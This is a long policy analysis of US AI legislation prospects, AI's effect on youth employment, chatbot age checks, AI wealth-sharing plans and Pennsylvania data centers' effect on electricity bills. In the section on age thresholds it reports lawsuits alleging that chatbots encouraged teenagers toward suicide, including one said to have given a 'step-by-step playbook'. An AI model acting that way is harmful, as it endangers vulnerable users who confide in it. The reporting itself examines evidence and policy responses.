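Uncertainty is a good reason to keep a first law narrow and easy to revise. Lawmakers need not wait for a commission before requiring companies to keep records, contain their agents during tests and admit investigators after a serious incident, because these duties would be useful whether the danger is large or small. The case for studying first is much stronger for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a long pause in development or a licence that only a few companies could afford.

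### Counting votes in the next Congress

Disagreement, as well as ignorance, has kept Congress from acting. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation with Anthropic's backing, told the Hindustan Times that supporters may have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down an errant model, and on whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also include liability and children's use of chatbots. An assessment could inform the first question a little, but both are mainly disagreements about how much power the government should have, which better evidence rarely settles.

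The Senate can agree almost unanimously on AI. On 1 July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have penalised states for enforcing their own AI laws. Fetterman and McCormick both voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the provision. The count exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz had championed the provision and voted against it only after he had clearly lost, and because senators who wanted strong federal rules could vote alongside those who wanted to leave AI rules to the states. The vote showed that Congress would not override state laws with nothing to replace them, but it did not settle what the replacement should be.

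Voter pressure has since grown. In a Politico poll in September, 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. That question combined two issues, and a voter angry about a local data center may have no opinion on testing models.

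The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By early the next morning, they had gone from 47 Senate seats to at least 54, according to *John Fetterman doesn’t matter anymore* (King, 2026). Ending debate on most bills still takes 60 votes, so with 54 seats they would need at least six Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if all 100 senators vote, 67 senators, including at least 13 Republicans.

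McCormick's vote would now help a safety bill more than Fetterman's. In the outgoing Senate, which Republicans controlled 53 to 47, Fetterman's willingness to break with his party could decide a close vote. After the election, Malcolm Kenyatta, a Democratic state representative in Pennsylvania, wrote, "We just Fetterman proofed the U.S. Senate." On AI, however, Democrats have trouble finding Republican support, and McCormick is one of the few Republicans who have said in print that the September accord is not enough.

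Fetterman has also lost much of his standing in Pennsylvania. Governor Josh Shapiro said in November that Democrats were "lining up" to challenge Fetterman in the 2028 primary (Schroppe, 2026, *Democrats are 'lining up' to primary Fetterman in 2028, Shapiro says*). Polls put Fetterman's favourability among Pennsylvania Democrats at about 20% (Moon, *John Fetterman Calls Himself a 'Pro Data Center Democrat'*). He has not said whether he will run again.

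In his first interview after the election, on 14 November, he urged Democrats to "take the win" and work with Republicans on Social Security, affordability and AI instead of pursuing investigations. He again rejected a moratorium and called the competition with China "our Manhattan Project now". He also said he might leave the party if Chris Van Hollen, a progressive from Maryland, became majority leader.

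Hickenlooper, who joined McCormick's robotics bill, has proposed a Senate select committee on AI, which is one of the closest proposals to what Fetterman and McCormick asked for. WFTV reports that Van Hollen backed the idea while he was challenging Schumer for the leadership. The committee could hold public hearings and demand records. The Senate can create it by its own resolution, so Trump could not veto it, but opponents could use the Senate's rules to delay the vote.

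Hickenlooper wants the committee to speed up legislation, and he has asked the next leader for a "day one plan for responsible regulation". Other senators are less keen. Cruz said that taking AI away from his Commerce Committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wants to see the details. Bernie Sanders, the likely chairman of the committee that handles health, education and labour, did not immediately endorse the idea. AI is one of the biggest subjects in politics, so senators who are about to take over committees have an obvious reason not to hand it to a new one.

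The incoming majority does not seem to be waiting for an assessment. Schumer's office said in November that he was working with future committee heads on "comprehensive legislation" to address AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers. Before the election, MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that Maria Cantwell, who in October published a plan for federal standards and audits, could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Cruz said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

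Fetterman and McCormick had announced no joint bill, hearing or commission on AI's risks by early December. If they still want a commission, the annual defence bill is the obvious place for it, since Congress used one to create the 2018 commission. Trump might well sign a bill that ordered a study without restricting anyone. Democrats would have less reason to accept such a bill if it delayed a safety law, unless it also let the commissioners subpoena company records and required them to finish within months.

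## Jobs, children and who gains from AI

Fetterman and McCormick want the government to protect workers and children now, without waiting for an assessment of AI's risks. They also want ordinary Americans to own a share of what AI earns. Their case on jobs starts from the claim, quoted in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette, that "early data suggest AI creates jobs, especially for blue-collar workers".

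### What the early data show about jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that employ more than 26 million workers. Their sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

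Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. This is good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but weak evidence that it creates jobs, because employment grows in most years anyway and firms that survive for five years tend to grow faster than the economy.

Young workers have fared worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more young workers left or were laid off. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright,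 but was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them work.

The economists do not say that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the economists set up the analysis.

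McCormick claimed more specifically in his July speech that the companies investing most heavily in AI were expanding their payrolls. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France on 8 October, comes close to testing this for France. It covers about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which reported using AI intensively in early 2026. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*, total employment at the heavy users did not differ significantly from that at other firms, but their hiring of young people was weaker.

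In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 8% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports a gap of about 21 percentage points for that age group but under four for people over 50. Firms do not seem to have switched to temporary contracts, since young people's hires on all contracts fell by 22% in the exposed occupations. Fewer permanent contracts ended, too. French law makes it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so a firm that needs fewer people may stop replacing those who leave. But the researchers measured AI use only once, in 2026, so they cannot show that it came before the change in hiring.

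A Banque de France (2026) analysis of a survey of euro-area firms gives some support to McCormick's claim. In manufacturing and services, firms that used AI more expected their employment to grow faster. But these are only expectations, and a growing firm may have more money to spend on AI. The survey shows no clear pattern in construction, which employs many blue-collar workers.

Canada does not fit the American pattern. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, the hiring rate among 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the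 study, pointed to American tariffs, immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. The age group also includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants, so its average could hide weaker hiring of new graduates. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019 unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but workers in those occupations have not lost or left jobs at an unusual rate.

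AI probably explains only part of young people's trouble finding work in the United States as well. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that a general shortage of job openings added 2.9 percentage points to unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025. A shift by employers towards AI-related roles and specialised skills added 1.1 points, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. That is a little over a quarter of the combined increase.

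Older workers may not be safe either. The credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, compared job vacancies within each sector in the third quarter of 2026. For every additional 10 points of exposure to AI, vacancies had grown 12.4% less since ChatGPT's launch, and posts requiring more than four years' experience did about as badly as junior ones. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports similar results for Germany and Sweden. Vacancies can fall well before employment does, so this does not contradict the American finding about experienced workers, and it may be an early warning.

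The blue-collar half of the senators' claim has a simpler basis. Building data centers and power plants requires electricians, welders and pipefitters, and McCormick said in July that trade schools could not keep up with the demand. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made a similar point about data-center and chip-factory projects in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow by about 9% between 2024 and 2034, against about 3% for all occupations, though AI is only one reason. Because these jobs depend on construction spending, many will end if the spending does.

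The senators would have been more accurate to say that early data show no large overall loss of jobs, fewer openings for young people in some kinds of office work, and strong demand for people who can build things. That is still fairly good news for the towns where the senators grew up, but less so for young accounting graduates there.

### Training, and who should pay for it

The senators want workers to have "the training and skills to succeed in the AI era". The most concrete policy McCormick has offered is the extension of Pell Grants to job training courses of eight to 15 weeks, which took effect in July 2026. A course qualifies only if at least 70% of its students finish and at least 70% of those find work, which should keep out some of the worst courses.

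Short courses suit the trades that McCormick describes better than they suit shrinking office jobs. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but had grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. A classroom course mostly teaches what is written down, which is what language models reproduce best. Apprenticeships give beginners practice, and Liccardo wants more of them, along with tax credits for employers and universities that plan courses together.

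Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, says companies already invest heavily in retraining and do not need a mandate. *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (Mollenkamp) reports that Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution doubts this spending will be enough, because firms find it hard to justify. A firm that trains a worker well may lose them to a competitor. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the AI plan of Michigan Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, proposes a tax on automation to fund free education, apprenticeships and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job.

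The senators also say the country must "stay vigilant". A bill from Josh Hawley, Mark Warner and Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, would make this more concrete by requiring public companies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had fired, hired or started retraining "substantially due to" AI. Reason magazine calls the phrase ambiguous and suspects that the sponsors want the figures as grounds for interfering in business decisions. Reason is right about the ambiguity, since economists with millions of payroll records still can't isolate AI's effect. But a company knows more than they do about why it left a post empty, and even imperfect reports would help Congress decide whom to train.

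### An age threshold for AI

Fetterman and McCormick want "age thresholds for AI usage" to prevent the exploitation of children. A chatbot company cannot see its users, so it needs another way to check their ages. It can ask for a date of birth, but any child can make one up. It can ask for a passport or driving licence, which is much more reliable but also reveals the user's identity. Or it can estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, but the estimate may be off by several years, which matters a great deal if the limit is 16 and the user is 15. With any of these methods, the company has to check adults too, because it cannot otherwise tell which users are children.

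The best-developed proposal is Hawley's GUARD Act, which has 12 co-sponsors, eight of them Democrats. It would bar companies from providing anyone under 18 with AI companions, which are roughly chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. The bill would also ban chatbots that produce sexually explicit material for minors. Semafor reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want criminal penalties for companies whose products have sexual interactions with minors or steer them towards self-harm. Reason, which opposes much of the bill, considers it the most likely to become law of the current AI bills from Hawley and other members. It had not become law by early December 2026.

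The GUARD Act's age check would affect more people than its ban. A 15-year-old could still use an ordinary chatbot for homework, but chatbot companies would have to freeze every account until the user had proved their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that "every chatbot interaction could feasibly be linked to your verified identity". People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, so a leak could be much worse than a leaked password. The magazine Reason points out that AU10TIX, which verifies identities for TikTok, Uber and X, left personal information exposed for more than a year.

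Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed device-level age limits, which could avoid some of this risk. A parent could enter a child's age once when setting up a phone, and the phone could then share with each app only that the user is under 16. Utah already requires companies such as Google and Apple to verify users' ages. Device-level limits would spare people from sending a passport to every chatbot company, but they would fail on a shared computer or a phone that a parent had set up carelessly. They also would not stop a teenager from running an open-weight model at home, and McCormick wants open-weight development to remain the default.

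Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, has a milder proposal for AI companions. It would require operators to verify ages, obtain parental consent and block sexually explicit conversations on children's accounts. Letting parents decide is attractive if companions help some lonely teenagers and harm others. It works less well for children whose parents are inattentive, and those children may be the most likely to want a companion.

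Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, have also proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies over harm from their products. The threat of lawsuits would give companies a reason to make their chatbots safer for everyone without checking users' identity documents, but mainly after someone had been hurt. Reason objects that people, not tools, are responsible for malicious uses, and compares AI companies to gun makers. That argument is weak when the product itself allegedly encouraged a child to die.

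Two deaths have shaped this debate. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, shot himself in February 2024 after allegedly becoming obsessed with a Character.AI companion. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT gave him a "step-by-step playbook" for suicide. Cases like these show how a chatbot could do terrible harm, but not how often that happens or whether other conversations have prevented suicides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress even without chatbots.

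Semafor describes some research on children and technology as contested. Reason argues that no technology should be judged by its harms alone, since car crashes kill more than 40,000 Americans a year and nobody sensible would ban cars. But every state sets a minimum driving age and tests people before they drive alone. The stronger objection to an age threshold is that a broad one would keep children from useful tools. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, which backs some age restrictions, says children need to learn to use AI.

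The evidence supports limiting children's use of AI companions more strongly than limiting their use of all AI. Companions offer children little that general chatbots can't, and the worst allegations concern long, intimate conversations. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, without a federal law requiring it. But the Raine case suggests that general chatbots can have long, intimate conversations too, so a law would have to cover products based on how they behave, not only on how companies market them.

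The politics of age checks are unusually favourable. Even the White House, which had tried to stop states from regulating AI, recommended in March 2026 that Congress consider "commercially reasonable, privacy protective, age-assurance requirements". The courts are harder to predict. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify ages, but most conversations with chatbots have nothing to do with pornography, and judges might protect adults' access to those conversations more strongly.

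### Ways to share the gains

In July, McCormick supported his concern about wealth by saying that the richest 1% hold almost one-third of the country's wealth, up from under a quarter in 1989, while the poorer half of Americans hold only 2.5%. The Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates support his figures, showing the top 1% with about 23% in 1989 and just under 32% in the third quarter of 2025, and the bottom half with about 2.5%. The bottom half had about 3.5% in 1989 and under 1% after the 2008 financial crisis, so its share has recently been recovering.

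Who gains from AI depends more on who owns shares than on total wealth, much of which is houses and pensions. The top 1% hold about half of all shares and mutual funds that households own directly, and the bottom half hold about 1%. If AI moves income from wages to profits, most Americans will receive very little of that income through their investments.

| Plan | Who pays | Who owns the assets | What a household receives |
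|---|---|---|---|
| McCormick's Invest America accounts | The Treasury, then families, employers and donors who choose to add money | The child | An investment account for each eligible child |
| Sanders's half-share | Existing shareholders of the major AI companies | A federal fund | Possible dividends and more public services |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not settled | A fund on behalf of all citizens | A stake in AI-driven growth, with no stated amount |
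| Kelly's AI fund | Leading AI companies | No public shareholding | Retraining and higher unemployment pay for people who need them |

Invest America accounts already exist, under the name Trump Accounts. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. Relatives, employers and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. At a return of 7% a year, the government's $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. A child whose family also added $5,000 every year would have more than $170,000. The accounts would therefore spread share ownership but could also widen the gap between rich and poor children.

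The deposits are also small. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, so the deposits cost roughly $3.6 billion annually, about 0.002% of US household wealth. Most adults get nothing. McCormick's other model, the school-choice tax credit, goes to people who donate to scholarship funds and doesn't give anyone a share in AI.

Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger plan, a federal fund that would take a 50% stake in the major AI companies, along with voting shares and half the seats on each board. He argues that the public deserves this because AI companies built their models from the public's writing, art and online posts. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reports that the fund could pay dividends or support Medicare and education, and that Sanders compared it to Alaska's fund, which pays residents around $1,000 a year from oil and mining revenue.

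Matching Alaska with a payment of $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. If the money came from dividends on a half-share, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $680 billion, more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies together paid in 2024. AI profits may grow enough to make this possible, but households should not expect payments of that size soon, especially if the fund also pays for Medicare.

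Sanders wants the board seats so that the government can block decisions that hurt the public. That could help with safety, since directors can stop a dangerous project long before a regulator hears about it. The plan would also give the government a large financial interest in companies it is supposed to restrain, and a president could be tempted to regulate them less strictly to protect the fund's value. McCormick says seizing half the equity would cripple "the engine of American prosperity", and NetChoice compares government stakes to state control in China. In *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea*, former New York mayor Mike Bloomberg accuses both parties of seeing "immediate dollar signs".

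He includes Republicans because Trump likes the idea too. In June Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, and spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". This sounds much like the ownership stake Fetterman and McCormick called for in October.

OpenAI's version is friendlier to the industry. In April 2026 it suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. Such a fund could hold shares without appointing directors, so it might satisfy both the senators' wish for wide ownership and McCormick's objection to a seizure. But its value to a household depends almost entirely on who puts in the money and how much, and a company proposing it has an interest in keeping its own contribution small.

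Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, focuses instead on workers' needs. His 2025 plan, "AI for America", would use contributions from leading AI companies to pay for retraining, higher unemployment payments and energy infrastructure. This would probably help someone who lost a job to AI more than a small dividend would, but people who kept their jobs would receive no payment, and nobody would get an ownership stake. An industry lobbyist asked how the government could measure social disruption and tax it, and Muro, who supports the plan's aims, agrees that Kelly has not made clear how the fund would work. A tax on profits or revenue would avoid the measurement problem, because nobody would need to prove which layoffs AI had caused.

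Hawley opposes government ownership of AI companies but has not ruled out taxing them to finance a public fund. The fund could buy ordinary shares on the stock market, as Norway's does, and credit each American with an equal part. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, and the government would not need a seat on any board. The senators agree that everyone should have a stake, but their first disagreement could be over the tax rate, which Congress would have to set.

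## Data centers in Pennsylvania

Fetterman and McCormick disagree with their constituents most about data centers. The lines quoted from their joint article don't address the subject, so this section relies on what each has said separately. Both want Pennsylvania to build many more data centers so that the United States has the computing power to stay ahead of China.

McCormick's July 2025 energy summit in Pittsburgh produced announcements of $92 billion in new energy and AI investment and tens of thousands of jobs, according to his speech a year later. Amazon also pledged $20 billion in 2025 for data centers in the state. By early November 2026, developers had proposed or begun work on about 70 "hyperscale" (very large) data center projects, according to PhillyVoice (2026), citing an independent dashboard. Local opposition had stopped or delayed more than 20 others. One developer gave up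 on a site in Upper Hanover, near Philadelphia, because it had "underestimated the public outcry". Another, in the Poconos, offered residents $10,000 checks.

Some of the largest projects are going ahead. Work began in September on a $10 billion data hub in Shippingport, an old coal-plant town on the Ohio River (Zito, 2026, *Ground Broken on a Rust Belt Powerhouse*).

In July, a Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Pennsylvania voters would oppose an AI data center in their community. A month later, six in ten likely voters opposed building data centers for AI in a poll for The Philadelphia Inquirer, The New York Times and Siena University. The second question was not about respondents' own communities, which may explain the smaller figure. In a national Fox News poll in July, 76% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans opposed a data center near them, according to Truthout's *Fetterman Backs Trump's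 Insulting Comments Berating Opponents of Data Centers*.

The industry interprets public opinion differently. In a Susquehanna Polling and Research poll commissioned by the American Infrastructure Alliance, only 36% of likely Pennsylvania voters supported data center projects at first. Support rose to 80% after the pollsters described specific commitments that developers might make to communities. That support depends on developers keeping their promises, and the people packing local hearings doubt that they will. Still, the poll suggests that many voters object more to the terms of the projects than to the data centers themselves. Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for the House in northeastern Pennsylvania, made a similar argument in an advertisement quoted by Fortune (2026). "Big Tech needs to pay their own way," she said, and she asked for local union labour, clean water and no tax breaks.

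### A covenant or a moratorium

McCormick had accepted much of this criticism in July. He said developers had used shell companies to buy land, brought "lawyers instead of answers" to hearings, and withheld from residents how much power and water a project would need. He proposed a covenant between developers and communities, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick. Developers would pay for their own power and transmission and stop seeking tax abatements. They would choose suitable sites, cool their machines efficiently, comply strictly with permits, hire locally, buy American, and support nearby schools and businesses. They would also disclose their plans for power, water, land and taxes early enough for residents to change them.

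The terms are good, but McCormick did not say who would enforce them. Township supervisors, many of them part-time, would have to bargain with some of the richest companies in the world. They also have limited power to refuse, because Pennsylvania courts generally require a municipality to allow every lawful kind of land use somewhere within its borders.

State House Bill 1834, from Democrat Rob Matzie, would make one part of the covenant binding by directing the state's utility commission to charge data centers all the costs of connecting to the local distribution system. "We don't want grandma's bill to go up," Matzie says (Cornwell, *Pennsylvania Legislators Push Package of Electric Affordability Bills*).

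Fetterman has said more about opposing a moratorium on data centers than about the terms for building them. Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal as 'China First'* reports that he wrote in March, "A moratorium is China First," and promised "appropriate guardrails" in the same post.

Governor Josh Shapiro once took a similar position, promising that Pennsylvania would be "all in" on AI and the infrastructure it needs. On 18 August 2026 he signed an order that strengthens local control over data centers and sets stricter standards for their energy use and transparency. Stacy Garrity, his Republican opponent in the governor's race, had called remote rural areas "perfect" for data centers, but during the campaign she asked for a temporary pause so that communities could update their zoning laws. Fetterman, a Democrat, calls such a pause a gift to China.

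Other states went further. In mid-July New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed what McCormick described as the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed a moratorium in August that would last until the state had audited data centers' energy use. Egger reports in *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers* that Abbott boasted of halting up to 1,800 projects. Egger thinks fears about local effects are often "wildly overblown".

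The national moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has a much broader purpose. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) says the moratorium would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release and ensuring that workers share in the gains from AI. Those laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and let communities reject them. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar rules.

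The ban would apply until Congress had settled most of AI policy, even to a developer that built its own power plant, recycled its water and won the support of all its neighbours. The bill is therefore a poor remedy for high electricity bills, though it could put great pressure on companies to accept AI regulation. Ocasio-Cortez described narrower conditions when she presented it, saying development could continue once companies provided their own energy and stopped free-riding on the public. McCormick's covenant contains nearly the same conditions but no ban to enforce them.

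### How a data center reaches a household bill

Moon reports that Fetterman told Fox News on 14 November that claims that data centers raise electricity bills were misinformation. McCormick treats higher bills as a real danger, so his covenant starts with them. Who is right depends partly on how Pennsylvania buys its power.

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity markets for Pennsylvania, all or part of 12 other states, and Washington, DC. Utilities and retail suppliers use those markets to buy electricity for their customers. They also have to pay for capacity, which is a power plant owner's promise that the plant will be available when the grid needs it.

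PJM buys capacity by auction. It forecasts peak demand for a future June-to-May year and adds a reserve. Plant owners then offer capacity at a price, as do customers willing to cut their use in an emergency. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when the next one would cost more than it is prepared to pay for extra reliability. Everyone whose offer is accepted gets the same price. PJM divides the cost among utilities and retail suppliers, largely according to how much their customers use at peak times, and those companies pass it on to their customers.

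A new data center raises the demand forecast, so PJM has to buy more capacity and accept more expensive offers. The higher price then applies to all the capacity, including plants that have been running for decades. If PJM needed 100 units at $100 each, and data centers raised that to 105 units at $150 each, the total would rise from $10,000 to $15,750. The data centers would pay $750 for their five units, and everyone else would pay $15,000 for the 100 units that used to cost $10,000.

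High prices should eventually attract new power plants, but plants take years to build. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that PJM's July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, brought in only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades and left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. The price hit a federally approved cap of $325 per megawatt of capacity per day. PJM calculated that it would have reached $554.72 without the cap. The price had been $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024.

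PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, blames data centers for much of the increase. It attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, or 46%, to existing and forecast data center demand. In *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*, Phillips gives these as the latest figures, from a 12 November report. Customers have not paid all of this yet, because two of the four years those auctions cover have not begun. Some suppliers have also fixed their costs through other contracts, so the auction totals overstate what customers will pay.

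Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (August 2026) is a better guide to current bills. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, including $11.11 from counting data centers in the capacity auctions. If its supplier passed that $11.11 on evenly, a household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $7.80 of it each month, or a little over 4% of a typical bill of about $175 from PECO, Philadelphia's electric utility. This estimate is rough because suppliers buy power at different times and households tend to use more at peak times than the average customer. It also omits any effect of data centers on the price of electricity itself or on transmission.

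Several factors besides data centers have raised bills. Wholesale power cost $38.34 more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier. Electricity itself accounted for $23.47 of that increase and capacity for $13.23. Most of the rise in electricity prices came from fuel and grid bottlenecks, although heavy demand from data centers can make bottlenecks worse. A typical PECO bill was due to rise by about $8.91, or 5.36%, from 1 December 2026, according to PhillyVoice's *Some PECO electric bills could increase on Dec. 1* (2026). PECO blamed growing demand, retiring power plants and higher capacity costs, and said it adds no markup to what it pays for supply.

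Some politicians have exaggerated how much data centers raise residents' electricity bills. PolitiFact found that Senator Elizabeth Warren had misused a figure of 267%, which was the rise in wholesale prices at some points on the grid near data centers, not the rise in what residents pay. But it also found that data center demand was a big driver of residential prices in some areas.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), which opposes bans, objects that data centers used only 1% of Pennsylvania's electricity in 2025, and blames PJM's rules for rising bills. The 1% figure may be right, but it is a poor measure of what data centers cost Pennsylvanians, because PJM buys capacity for the whole region and for demand it expects years ahead. A data center in Virginia, or one that is only forecast, can therefore raise bills in Pennsylvania. The group also reports that data centers accounted for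 0.3% of the state's water use, which is more reassuring.

Fetterman is therefore wrong to dismiss the claim about bills as misinformation. The evidence comes from the official monitor of the market where Pennsylvania's utilities buy power. Maryland's consumer advocate says PJM's board has acknowledged that data center demand is a root cause of the shortage and the higher costs.

The monitor wants PJM to leave forecast data center demand out of the capacity market and require data centers to bring their own new generation. On 27 November consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Maryland and three other states asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates PJM, to postpone the next auction, due on 9–15 December. The monitor expects that auction to add another $5 billion to $10 billion in data center costs. PJM's board replied that buying less capacity would make the grid less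 reliable and that the price cap already protects customers. The board's concern about reliability is reasonable if the data centers open, since they will draw power whether or not PJM has counted them. But if many are abandoned, as some in Pennsylvania have been, households will have paid for unneeded capacity.

McCormick's covenant has a similar aim to the monitor's proposal, but a township cannot negotiate the price of capacity in 13 states. Even if Upper Hanover had won perfect terms from its developer, its residents would still have paid more because of data centers elsewhere. McCormick says new gas plants at Homer City and Shippingport will each add a gigawatt to the grid. Those two gigawatts would cover less than a third of July's shortfall. PJM plans a one-time purchase to cover the whole shortfall, and in October it proposed dividing the cost according to where demand from very large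 customers is growing. A rule like that, or a requirement that data centers bring new generation, would protect households much better than a promise to one community.

### Claims of Chinese propaganda

Fetterman also said in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fetterman* that "a lot of the opposition has been driven by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. In July, McCormick made the milder claim that Chinese and Russian outlets warn Americans about data centers' bills and water use while Beijing cuts power costs for its own AI facilities.

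At least one covert campaign did exist. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators asked in Chinese for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The operators produced comments and comics claiming that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI banned the accounts.

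OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity, Gizmodo reported. "The debate existed already," Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if people blamed China for the opposition, so its finding that the campaign failed is fairly persuasive. Graphika, a social media analysis company, had tracked the opposition for a year without finding organised or large-scale foreign influence, according to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. Industry groups that blame China admitted to Axios that they could not say precisely how many of the hostile posts came from there.

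A larger campaign could have gone undetected, because OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products. But Pennsylvanians could tell that their bills were going up without seeing a comic from a Chinese campaign. Capacity prices had jumped in the 2025/26 auction, held in July 2024, long before OpenAI exposed the fake American personas.
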